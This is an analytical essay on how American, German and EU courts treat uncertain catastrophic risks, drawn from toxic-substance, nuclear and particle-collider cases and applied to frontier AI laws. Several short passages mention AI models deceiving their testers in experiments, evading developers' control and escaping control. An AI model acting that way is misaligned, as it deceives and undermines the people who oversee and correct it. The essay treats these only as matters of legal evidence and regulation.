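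OSHA expected employers to spend about $266 million on equipment and $34 million a year after the first year. An industry witness estimated that the lower limit would prevent at most one leukaemia death and one other cancer death every six years. On those figures, the recurring costs alone come to about $100 million per death avoided. OSHA rejected the witness's estimate because it thought the data were too poor to show how risk varied with dose.

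In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the limit by five votes to four, though no single explanation had a majority. The statute authorized standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk and that the new limit would reduce it, and could not make industry prove that 10 ppm was safe.

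Stevens and two of the others added that OSHA had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed. The harm itself could still be unlikely, since an agency can be fairly sure that workers face a one-in-a-thousand chance of death.

Stevens gave two examples of where the line might fall. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant. These examples seem to leave agencies less room for judgment than the millionfold gap between them suggests, because the first figure is for a single drink and the second is for repeated exposure. Someone who drinks four glasses of that water a day for 70 years has a total risk of about 1 in 10,000, which is only about ten times smaller than the petrol risk. If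 220 million Americans did the same, about 320 of them would die of it every year.

Within these limits, Stevens left agencies considerable freedom. He wrote that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty. OSHA could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and so risk protecting workers too much rather than too little.

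Two justices in the majority in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* went further than the significant-risk test. Lewis Powell would also have required a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits. William Rehnquist thought Congress had unconstitutionally given OSHA a decision that belonged to legislators, because the statute gave no guidance on how safe a workplace must be when no safe level is known. In dissent, Thurgood Marshall accused the plurality of ignoring the statute's plain meaning. The clause on toxic substances required OSHA to ensure, as far as feasible, that "no employee" would suffer material impairment, and did not mention significant risk.

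According to H2O, an open law casebook, OSHA tried to follow the plurality's language in its later rules. In 1987, after workers had waited nine years, the agency adopted the 1 ppm limit again, this time justifying it with better evidence. It estimated that a working lifetime at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per thousand workers, far above Stevens's example. When OSHA tried to save time by setting limits for 428 substances at once, a federal appeals court struck them all down in 1992 because the agency had not shown a significant risk for each substance.

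### Whether the price counts

The Supreme Court took up Powell's point about cost a year after the benzene decision, in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, and about one in twelve current and former cotton mill workers had its most disabling form. OSHA estimated that its new dust limit would cost $656.5 million, and manufacturers argued that the benefits had to justify this cost. The Court disagreed by five votes to three. The statute required protection "to the extent feasible", and Justice William Brennan read "feasible" to mean capable of being done. He reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits and had put workers' health first wherever industry could achieve the protection.

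OSHA also had much better evidence in this case. Its data showed that byssinosis rates rose with dust levels, and the disease was already common in the mills. Once an agency proves a significant risk under this statute, it does not have to show that the lives saved are worth the money.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, by contrast, allowed the EPA to restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk", but only by the "least burdensome" means that gave adequate protection. After ten years of work, the EPA banned almost all asbestos products in 1989. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). Nobody doubted that asbestos kills, so the case depended on whether the EPA had justified the cost of banning each product.

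| Product | Lives the EPA expected to save | Cost of the ban | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products together | 148 to 202 | $450–800 million | about $2–5 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Roof coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

The judges considered the asbestos ban product by product and found its cost indefensible for pipe, coatings and shingles, although the cost of the ban as a whole looks reasonable. They observed that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than a dozen Americans over the same 13 years, about twice as many people as those three bans would save. Most of the expected benefit came from banning asbestos brakes, but the EPA had not properly considered evidence that brakes without asbestos might cause more road deaths. It had also chosen a ban without estimating the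 cost of milder options between the existing rules and a ban.

The EPA had counted lives saved only up to 2000 and treated everything later as an additional, unquantified benefit. The court held that unquantified benefits may decide a close case but cannot make up for a large gap between costs and measured benefits. Any law against catastrophe would struggle to satisfy this rule, since most of its benefit would come from preventing events that nobody can quantify. The court left the ban in place for new uses of asbestos and for products that manufacturers had already abandoned, where it cost existing businesses little.

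### New statutes and the end of Chevron deference

Congress has since changed some of the statutory language that decided these cases. In 1977 it replaced "will endanger" in the Clean Air Act with language covering pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health, which confirmed Wright's reading. In 2016 it removed the "least burdensome" requirement from the Toxic Substances Control Act. The EPA now does not consider cost when it decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, but it must still do so when it chooses a restriction. In March 2024, 33 years after its loss in *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, the agency used the amended law to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still in use in the United States.

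Courts also now decide for themselves what such words mean. In 2024 *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), which had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges may still learn from the agency's view, and Congress can still expressly leave a question to an agency's discretion. The Court added that earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* remain valid.

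*Loper Bright* would affect the two main holdings of *Ethyl* differently if the case arose today. The D.C. Circuit gave "great deference" to the EPA's interpretation of "endanger", which a modern court could not do. A court might still accept that interpretation, because Wright also concluded from the text and structure of the act that the EPA was right. His second holding, that the agency had a rational basis in the evidence for finding a significant risk, does not depend on *Chevron*. *Loper Bright* therefore makes it riskier for an agency to interpret an old statute broadly to cover a new danger, but it does not require more proof that the danger exists.

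For AI, this matters most to federal regulators. If the Federal Communications Commission adopted a national disclosure standard for AI models, a court would first decide for itself whether the communications statutes cover such models at all. The decision does not bind state courts when they interpret state laws such as New York's RAISE Act.

### Applying the toxic cases to AI

A developer who challenges SB 53 might cite the benzene case and demand proof of a significant risk. The argument would be weak because Stevens was interpreting a limit that Congress had placed on OSHA, and no such limit binds California's legislature unless it comes from the Constitution. The case would matter more if a state agency wrote rules under one of the new laws, because a court could read "material" in the laws' definition of catastrophic risk as a threshold much like "significant". A legislature that wants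 its regulators to act on weaker evidence should choose a word closer to "endanger".

The scientific evidence is harder to apply to AI. Asbestos, lead and benzene had all injured people at high doses, so experts could extrapolate from those injuries to the risk from smaller exposures. Experts on AI have to extrapolate from laboratory tests and minor incidents to a disaster larger than any on record. Finding that a model deceives its testers in an experiment is roughly comparable to finding fibres in a rat's gut wall. The AI experiment shows that something can happen under artificial conditions, and the parties will argue about whether it would happen outside them. The difficulty is greatest for loss of control, which has no record of past disasters. Brown's testimony in *Reserve Mining*, by contrast, depended on his certainty that asbestos causes cancer in humans.

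More time may not solve this problem. OSHA fixed its benzene rule with better studies of exposed workers, and the EPA could measure the fall in blood lead, because harms spread over thousands of people eventually appear in statistics. Legal Planet's *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* (2009) warns that the demand for numbers may already cause trouble for parts of climate policy, such as estimates of economic damage. That demand is harder to meet for a single catastrophe, which produces no statistics until it happens.

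The significant-risk test also measures danger to an individual worker. A yearly risk of one in a million for everyone on Earth could mean about 8,000 separate deaths every year, or a one-in-a-million chance each year that everyone dies at once. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, and Stevens had no reason to distinguish them. Wright's reading of "endanger" can account for the difference because it considers the severity of the harm, but neither he nor the judges in *Reserve Mining* had to consider a harm on that scale.

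Matching the remedy to the evidence works well for frontier safety laws. Reports and published frameworks burden a developer far less than closure would have burdened Silver Bay, so a court that follows *Reserve Mining* should accept weaker evidence for them. Gradual remedies are less suited to sudden disasters. Asbestos cancers take at least 20 years to develop, and the judges could give Reserve more time because they saw no imminent hazard and could shorten the timetable if new research alarmed them. A court may get no such warning before a model helps someone release a virus.

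## Nuclear accidents and particle colliders: courts and remote disasters

In cases about nuclear plants and particle colliders, judges had to consider disasters that had rarely or never happened. The evidence was mostly computer models, physical theory and expert opinion, whereas experts on asbestos and benzene could start from workers who had fallen ill. Many of the experts in the nuclear and collider cases worked for the organisation that wanted to go ahead with the project.

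Most of the American cases arose under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must publish an environmental impact statement describing the foreseeable effects and the alternatives. NEPA does not require the agency to choose the safest option. Judges therefore decided only whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, could leave an improbable disaster out of its analysis, not whether a reactor was safe enough. Frontier safety laws are similar in that they mainly require AI developers to describe a possible disaster and plan for it.

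### Predictions at the frontiers of science

Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and in the 1970s the United States had no permanent place to put it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nevertheless told its licensing boards to assume that a sealed underground repository would release no radioactive material, so no board could count the long-term danger from waste as a reason to refuse a licence. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged this assumption in court.

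*Vermont Yankee Revisited* (McChesney, 1983) recounts that the D.C. Circuit ruled against the NRC's rule twice and the Supreme Court reversed both rulings. In the second ruling, Judge Bazelon faulted the NRC for not letting the boards consider how uncertain the assumption was. This criticism was consistent with his opinion in *Ethyl*.

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for all eight participating justices that the NRC had acted lawfully. The agency had disclosed the uncertainty and concluded that it was too small to change the decision on any single plant. The zero was also only one entry in a table, and the NRC had deliberately set the other figures high. O'Connor stressed that the agency was "making predictions, within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally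 be at its most deferential".

The argument for this rule is that judges are least able to check an agency when the science is new. But the rule also means that courts review an agency most leniently when it knows the least. The forecast in *Baltimore Gas* concerned a nuclear waste repository that did not exist, and 33 years later the D.C. Circuit noted in *State of New York v. NRC* (2016) that the country still had no permanent solution for the waste.

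Courts applying this rule defer to agencies whether or not the agencies favour caution. A court following *Baltimore Gas* would probably defer to a federal agency that concluded AI models were very unlikely to escape control, and would owe the same deference to an agency that reached the opposite conclusion. California's legislature is not an expert agency, so it would have to rely on the deference that courts give to lawmakers.

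### Which disasters an agency may ignore

In the early 1970s regulators called the worst reactor accidents "Class 9". Opponents of a plant in North Carolina argued that such an accident would do so much damage that the risk was serious however unlikely the accident was, and they accused the regulator of looking only at the low probability. In *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. United States*, reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), the D.C. Circuit declined to judge the risk by severity alone or by probability alone. It upheld the impact statement because the regulator had considered both in general terms.

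The NRC lost a similar case over the Limerick plant, near Philadelphia. It had refused to consider design changes that would make a severe accident less harmful, relying on a general policy statement that such changes were unnecessary. In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), the Third Circuit held that a policy statement could not replace careful analysis. The NRC could have tried to show that severe accidents were too "remote and speculative" to consider, but it had never made that finding, and the judges would not make it for the agency.

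After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the dispute turned to terrorism. A utility wanted to store spent fuel in casks at Diablo Canyon, on the California coast, and a local group called San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace asked the NRC to consider the possibility of an attack on the casks. The NRC refused, saying that an attack was too remote as a matter of law and that nobody could quantify the risk.

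The Ninth Circuit ruled against the NRC in 2006. It reasoned that the agency could not plausibly call the possibility negligible when it was already spending heavily on defences against this kind of attack. The court also held that the lack of a calculated probability did not show that the risk was small, and that an agency can still describe what might happen and how bad it would be without one.

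The Third Circuit disagreed with the Ninth in 2009, in a case where New Jersey had asked the NRC to consider an airstrike on the Oyster Creek plant before renewing its licence for 20 years. Both courts had to address *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), in which the Supreme Court required a reasonably close causal connection between an agency's action and the harm. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*, the Ninth Circuit thought that decision irrelevant to terrorism. The Third Circuit relied on it, reasoning that an attack would be the independent act of a criminal and that the NRC does not control the airspace.

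Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) called this reasoning troubling because the judges had not considered NEPA's purpose. The criticism seems right, since a licence keeps the target in place for another 20 years and NEPA exists to make officials consider such consequences beforehand. But the Third Circuit also found that the NRC had already studied sabotage in general and expected it to do no more damage than other severe accidents, so New Jersey might have gained little from a second study.

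The disagreement matters for AI because a developer could make the same argument about weapons. If a terrorist uses a model to design a virus, the developer might deny having caused the attack because the terrorist is an independent criminal. No such person is involved when a model escapes control, so that harm is easier to trace to the developer, although the danger is harder to prove. SB 53 avoids most of the difficulty over independent criminals because its definition expressly covers a model that materially contributes to someone else's attack.

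Even in the Ninth Circuit, the duty to consider terrorism is not very demanding. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), a case about redeveloping a Navy site in San Diego, that court held that the Navy had to address a possible attack, but accepted the analysis the Navy had already done.

### Multiplying probability by consequence

In 2010, with no permanent repository expected soon, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that spent fuel could safely stay at a plant for 60 years after the reactor closed. Most of the fuel would spend years in deep pools of water, and it could catch fire if a pool drained. Four states, a Native American community and several environmental groups challenged the NRC's conclusion in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012).

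The D.C. Circuit found three gaps in the NRC's analysis. The NRC had not considered what would happen if the country never built a repository. It had judged future leaks by the mild effects of past ones, and cited its inspection programme as reassurance. It had also called pool fires unlikely without examining the harm they would do. The court held that an agency must consider both the probability and the consequences of an event, unless the event is so remote that its probability is effectively zero. The agency may conclude that the expected harm is insignificant only after multiplying the two.

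This is the P × L from Hand's formula, but here an agency must work it out before it acts. Because of the ruling, the NRC suspended final decisions on affected licences for about two years while it redid the study. The D.C. Circuit upheld the new study in 2016.

The Supreme Court has since told judges to interfere less with agencies' environmental reviews. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote basin in Utah. The D.C. Circuit had rejected an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages because it contained too little analysis of the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that courts should accept an agency's choices about the depth of its study if they fall within a "broad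 zone of reasonableness".

*Seven County* did not settle the disagreement about terrorism. Its emphasis on close causation supports the Third Circuit's position, but an attack on a reactor is a danger of the project itself, unlike an oil well many miles from a railway.

The decision's effect on cases about improbable disasters became clearer in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which the D.C. Circuit decided on 21 July 2026. In a general study for licence renewals, the NRC had rated the environmental impact of severe accidents as "small" because it multiplied the damage by a very low probability, not because it claimed an accident would do little damage. Two environmental groups objected that the study did not properly account for ageing components or for storms and floods made worse by climate change.

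The judges upheld the study, mainly because of its margin for error. The NRC's new estimates were on average about 120 times lower than the cautious estimates of 1996, which it had already considered small. Other factors would raise the risk only four- or fivefold. The groups offered no estimate suggesting that ageing or climate change could use up the rest of the margin. (The NRC described the fall as a "decrease of more than 10,000 percent", and the court repeated this, although nothing can fall by more than 100 percent.)

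The court distinguished this study from the one it had rejected in 2012. In the earlier case, the NRC had offered its inspection programme in place of an analysis. This time, the NRC had analysed severe accidents at length and mentioned its regulations as one reason not to expect more component failures. An AI safety framework could have a similar weakness to the earlier study if the developer answers every question about loss of control by saying that it monitors its models, without estimating the risk.

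A wide margin lets a court accept a study without resolving every scientific dispute, but AI developers will find it hard to show one. The NRC had data from decades of reactor operation, and 94 reactors were running at the end of 2024. If informed estimates of the risk of an AI disaster differ by a factor of a thousand, a hundredfold margin does not settle the matter. Calling a risk "small" also leaves out how bad the accident would be if it happened, which residents might want to know.

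### The suits to stop the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border in which two beams of particles collide at nearly the speed of light. CERN, an intergovernmental laboratory with 20 European member states at the time, built it to study the basic constituents of matter. Some critics feared that a collision would create a microscopic black hole that would slowly consume the Earth.

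Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, but nobody had observed this. CERN's safety report, by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, therefore also considered cosmic rays, which have struck the Earth and the stars for billions of years with more energy than the collider can produce. If such collisions made dangerous black holes, very dense stars called white dwarfs should have trapped some and disappeared. Astronomers can still see old white dwarfs, and the report found no risk.

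On 21 March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued over CERN's new collider in a federal court in Hawaii, without a lawyer. Wagner had already tried to stop the Long Island collider. They warned that the new machine might destroy the Earth by producing a black hole, strangelets, or magnetic monopoles, which are hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole. They struggled to find a law that CERN had broken, so they relied on NEPA and argued that the United States should have prepared an impact statement because it had helped pay for the machine.

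In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al.*, Chief Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the suit on 26 September 2008 because NEPA covers only "major Federal actions" and the U.S. role in the collider did not qualify. The United States had contributed $531 million of an estimated $5.84 billion, about 9%, and had agreed to help build 38 of roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets. It had no vote on CERN's council. The plaintiffs also cited the European precautionary principle, but Gillmor held that it was not part of American law. She acknowledged that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" but said it belonged in the political process.

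By then the machine had already broken down after nine days of operation, according to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world* (2009).

Wagner lost again in the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), a three-page unpublished decision. The judges held that he lacked standing because a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. They added that the American government's failure to write a report would not cause the Earth's destruction, and that no order could bind CERN, which nobody had properly served with the lawsuit.

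In *Beyond Nuclear*, by contrast, a very small accident risk gave people who lived near reactors standing. The evidence probably explains the difference. Reactor cores have melted, and the NRC itself publishes estimates of how often that might happen, while no scientific body had accepted that the collider posed any danger.

Suits in Europe also failed. A Swiss court dismissed one because a treaty gives CERN immunity, and the European Court of Human Rights refused an urgent request in a short e-mail that gave no reasons. No court in any of these cases heard the scientists testify and decided who was right.

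### Residual risk in German law

A German woman asked the courts to make her government use its CERN membership to prevent the experiments. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), found her complaint inadmissible on 18 February 2010 because she had not substantiated it. She could not give "a coherent account of how her fears would come about", according to a translation in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010).

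The judges added that a complainant who warns of the Earth's destruction must still describe a conceivable chain of events that leads to it. General distrust of physics was not enough. Otherwise, anyone could stop any experiment by naming a terrible enough result. This is a sensible answer to the Pascal problem, since the court required a mechanism before it would consider the size of the loss.

The same court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, had considered a more ordinary danger in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The case concerned a fast breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. German law allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The court had to decide whether parliament could set such an open standard when a failure might kill many people.

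The court upheld the law, reasoning that an open standard can become stricter as knowledge improves and so protects people better than fixed figures in a statute. It also held that the constitution does not require absolute safety, because human knowledge has limits and almost no technology could meet such a standard. Once practical reason rules out an accident, the court said, the remaining uncertainty is a residual risk that everyone must accept in a technological society. The decision to accept nuclear power belonged to parliament, which might have to reconsider it if new facts emerged.

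German safety law combines the probability of harm with its extent, so even a remote possibility can exceptionally count as a danger rather than a residual risk (Marburger 1981). The idea of practical reason leaves a good deal to judgment, and *Kalkar* gave that judgment mostly to regulators and elected politicians. The final decision on the reactor was political. Its builders finished it in the 1980s, but the government abandoned it in 1991 before it had produced any power.

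A complaint about AI would be more likely to meet the 2010 standard than the collider complaint was. Researchers have described how a model might deceive its developers or evade their control, and have observed some of the early steps in experiments. The later steps, from an evasive model to thousands of deaths, would need much more explanation. If a German court accepted the account as conceivable, it would probably follow *Kalkar* and ask whether the legislature had made a defensible choice.

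### Judging the experts instead of the physics

The law professor Eric Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, considered what a judge should do if a suit like Wagner's got past the procedural obstacles. He thought the usual methods would fail. American judges screen scientific witnesses under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), partly by asking whether scientists can test a theory and whether they generally accept it. But the only full test of a doomsday theory is the experiment the plaintiff wants to stop, and general acceptance means little when the plaintiff accuses the whole profession of misjudging the danger.

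Cost-benefit analysis gave Johnson no firm answer. Parson had shown that Posner's conclusion about the Long Island collider depended on the probability he chose. Johnson kept that probability but reached the opposite conclusion by slightly changing the guesses about the value of a life and of a year's research.

Johnson proposed that judges should leave the physics alone and estimate how likely the experts are to be wrong. He relied on a formula from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg:

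P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious mistake. If it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance is therefore about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

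Johnson proposes that judges look for four sources of error, one of which is weak theory. In 1999, physicists said colliders weren't powerful enough to make black holes, but others showed in 2001 that this might be wrong. Physicists then argued that any black holes would evaporate. After a leading theorist questioned that in 2004, they turned in 2008 to the survival of white dwarfs as evidence of safety. A safety argument that changes every few years deserves less confidence than a long-standing one, even if its conclusion stays the same.

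Scientists' work can also be faulty. A team reviewing the Long Island collider wrote that a risk below 1 in 5,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", then revised the paper after a Cambridge physicist objected. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists ignored a reaction in one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted five.

The remaining two sources concern the scientists. People who have spent their careers on a machine may persuade themselves that it is safe, and colleagues may keep quiet to avoid ridicule. Scientists may also have a direct interest in the result. Every major safety paper on the two colliders had an author with ties to one of the laboratories, and Johnson observed that a drug company relying on such a panel would face a scandal. Lawyers could investigate these problems with ordinary tools, such as sworn questioning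 and internal documents.

His proposal makes good use of judges' experience in assessing whether witnesses are honest and independent. Judges don't need to know physics to notice that a laboratory has reviewed itself. The proposal also gives laboratories a reason to arrange independent reviews before anyone sues.

But the method can measure only part of the formula. Internal e-mails might show that a report is unreliable, but not how likely a disaster is if the report is wrong. Biased scientists can be right, and a badly argued paper does not make black holes more dangerous. Almost any large project would also look suspicious on Johnson's criteria, since the people who understand it best usually work on it. Johnson thought a disaster very unlikely and took no position on whether a judge should stop the machine. A court that combined his doubts with an enormous potential loss could end up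 stopping nearly everything, which the German judges wanted to avoid.

### How far the analogy extends to AI

Johnson listed artificial intelligence among the dangers that courts might one day have to consider. Unlike CERN's scientists, who denied that their machine was dangerous, several AI developers have warned that their own technology could cause a catastrophe. Judges usually give more weight to a statement that harms the speaker's interests. A challenger might reply that such warnings attract publicity and encourage rules that small competitors cannot afford. It would be fair to question developers about this, but the heaviest duties in the three state laws fall on large developers.

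A company may sincerely believe that advanced AI could kill millions of people and still have strong commercial reasons to conclude that its next model is safe to release. Johnson's questions about bias are most useful for assessing that conclusion about the model. The state laws already provide some of what he wanted, through independent audits in Illinois and whistleblower protections in California and Illinois.

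Judges would have less outside evidence about AI than about the collider. Cosmic rays had been causing collisions similar to CERN's long before the collider was built, but no natural process trains frontier models. The collider's critics had to argue that physicists had misunderstood the stars, whereas AI experts disagree about a system with no comparable natural record.

The risk from an AI model depends on how its developer trains, tests and guards it, much as the risk from a reactor depends on its design and maintenance. Careful management at CERN, by contrast, could not change whether particle collisions create stable black holes. A judge who can't say whether loss of control is likely could still ask whether a developer has examined that risk and taken reasonable precautions. The nuclear cases are the better precedent for that inquiry, because judges in those cases repeatedly required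 an agency to study a disaster that nobody could predict with confidence, without first deciding that it would happen.

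## The precautionary principle in European courts

Walter Wagner's suit against the Large Hadron Collider relied partly on the precautionary principle, which Judge Gillmor refused to apply because it is not part of American law. In the EU, the founding treaties have named the principle as a basis of environmental policy since 1993, and EU courts also apply it to human health. The treaties don't define it, so judges worked out its meaning in cases about beef, antibiotics and pesticides.

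### The weak and strong forms

The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, restated its definition of the precautionary principle in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021). When the existence or size of a risk is uncertain, authorities may take protective measures without waiting for full proof that the risk is real and serious.

This is the weak form of the principle, under which uncertainty does not bar action. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a similar rule for threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people object to the weak form, since governments act under uncertainty all the time, but it gives no guidance on when to act or how much to spend.

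Under the strong form, whoever creates a risk must prove that the activity is safe before going ahead. Drug licensing works roughly this way, because a company can't sell a new medicine until it has given the regulator good evidence that it is safe. For AI, the weak form would let a government require safety reports even though experts dispute whether a model could escape control. The strong form would require the developer to prove that its model could not escape control, which nobody can do at present.

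The general precautionary principle that EU courts apply is the weak form. Some EU statutes, including the pesticide regulation in the *Bayer* case, add a version of the strong form.

### The ban on British beef

In March 1996 the British government announced that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, was the most likely explanation for ten cases of a new human brain disease. Nobody had proved the link. A week later the European Commission, the EU's executive, banned exports of British cattle and beef to the whole world.

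British farmers and exporters challenged the European Commission's 1996 ban on British beef exports, imposed over the risk that BSE posed to human health, and an English court referred the question to Luxembourg. The European Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1998 (*Case C-157/96*). It held that the uncertainty was so great that the Commission could act before the reality and seriousness of the danger became fully apparent.

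The British government brought its own case and asked the European Court of Justice to suspend the ban until judgment. The Court refused in a 1996 order. It acknowledged the economic and social damage in Britain but gave priority to health. It did not try to estimate how many infections the ban would prevent or what each would cost.

The danger turned out to be real, and 178 people in Britain eventually died of the human disease. These deaths support the decision to take the risk seriously, but they don't show how many lives the export ban saved, because people had been eating infected beef for years before it.

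### Pfizer and the four-step test

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance addressed how much evidence a government needs, which the beef ruling had not specified. The case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make healthy animals grow faster. It is chemically related to drugs that doctors use against some dangerous infections. In December 1998 the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, banned it as a feed additive along with three other antibiotics.

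The Council feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and pass the resistance to bacteria in people. There was good evidence that resistance would develop in the animals, but scientists disagreed about whether it would pass to people. The EU's own committee on animal nutrition had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where the concern was first raised. Pfizer, the drug's only producer, sued.

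The court upheld the ban. Its reasoning gives later judges a test with four steps:

1. The risk must not be purely hypothetical. As *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case, quotes the judges, a measure cannot rest on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The available science must support the risk adequately, though it need not prove it.
2. Experts must assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow. They should be independent and well qualified, and their work should be open to scrutiny. The authority may reject their conclusion if it explains why and relies on scientific evidence of comparable quality.
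3. The political authorities then decide how much risk society should accept. They may aim for a high level of protection, but they can't demand zero risk, because nobody can prove that a product will never do harm.
4. The measure must be proportionate. It must be suitable for its purpose, no less restrictive measure may be equally good, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to its aims.

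On complex scientific matters, judges apply the fourth step leniently and strike a measure down only if it is manifestly inappropriate. In *Pfizer*, they treated comparing costs and benefits as part of proportionality and held that protecting public health takes precedence over economic interests. Farmers could also raise animals without the drug. Pfizer had already tried and failed in 1999 to get the ban suspended. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the judge in that earlier ruling relied on how serious widespread resistance would be.

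The first step, like the German collider ruling, helps with the Pascal problem, but it requires a scientific basis and not just a coherent account of the danger. Its weakness is that the court never said how much support a conjecture needs to count as a documented risk. The Council won even though its own committee disagreed with it, so a determined government can probably satisfy the test whenever respectable scientists are divided.

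### Neonicotinoids and the burden of proof

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that spread through a plant, including its pollen and nectar. In March 2012 two studies in *Science* concluded that ordinary levels of two neonicotinoids could considerably harm honeybee and bumblebee colonies. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed the evidence and in January 2013 reported high acute risks to bees from several uses, along with many gaps in the data. That May the Commission banned many uses of three neonicotinoids on about 100 crops, and all use by amateurs. Bayer, which made two of the three, challenged the ban in the EU General Court and lost in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018). It lost its appeal in 2021.

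Bayer argued that the Commission had rushed. The European Court of Justice held that an exhaustive risk assessment cannot be required where the precautionary principle applies, because the principle is meant for cases where the science is uncertain. It also held that the Commission did not have to wait for studies already under way.

The judges did examine whether some of the risks were hypothetical. EFSA had studied treated seeds and granules, but the Commission also banned spraying on leaves. The General Court allowed this only if the Commission could reasonably assume that spraying posed similar risks. The evidence that the insecticide moved down from the leaves to the rest of the plant was too weak, but the court upheld the ban because spray also falls on the soil, where roots can absorb it.

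In its argument about amateur gardeners, Bayer cited a survey in which some 80% of people supposedly read pesticide labels always or most of the time, but the copy it gave the court showed 66%. Neither side had established how often gardeners misuse the products. The judges still accepted the ban on amateur use because the substances were highly toxic to bees and nobody supervises gardeners.

The European Court of Justice also explained that the Commission must first produce "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubt about whether a substance still meets the approval criteria. The manufacturer must then prove that it does. This shift in the burden of proof comes from the pesticide regulation, which requires a manufacturer to demonstrate safety when it applies for approval, and it may not extend to products that need no approval.

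Both sides agreed that deaths of individual bees increase the risk to a colony, but nobody knew how many deaths would destroy one. The court let the Commission act without knowing that threshold. A regulator might reason in the same way from small AI incidents to a catastrophe, but it would first have to show that the two are connected, which was not in dispute for the bees.

### How little cost analysis was enough

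Bayer also complained that the Commission had barely considered the economic damage. The main evidence on costs was a short summary of an industry study, which Bayer described as four bullet points, in an annex to an internal note. The General Court thought this sufficient. It reasoned that precise calculations are usually impossible under uncertainty, and that the Commission only had to learn the likely effects of acting and of not acting, and take them into account. The higher court agreed, noting that farmers in some member states had managed without these insecticides and that governments could grant exemptions.

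On the same day in 2018, in a case brought by the chemical company BASF, the General Court annulled most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed the costs at all. A European authority must therefore consider costs, but a very brief analysis may be enough.

The American court in *Corrosion Proof Fittings* demanded far more than European courts do, and the EPA's asbestos ban would probably have survived in Europe. Their leniency makes the European approach better suited to catastrophic risks, where nobody can precisely calculate the benefits of regulation. But it also gives judges little basis for recognizing a wasteful measure, because they can't say much about whether a ban is proportionate without knowing at least roughly what it costs and prevents.

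### Systemic risk under the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such a risk is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and could significantly affect the EU market through the models' reach or through their actual or "reasonably foreseeable" effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

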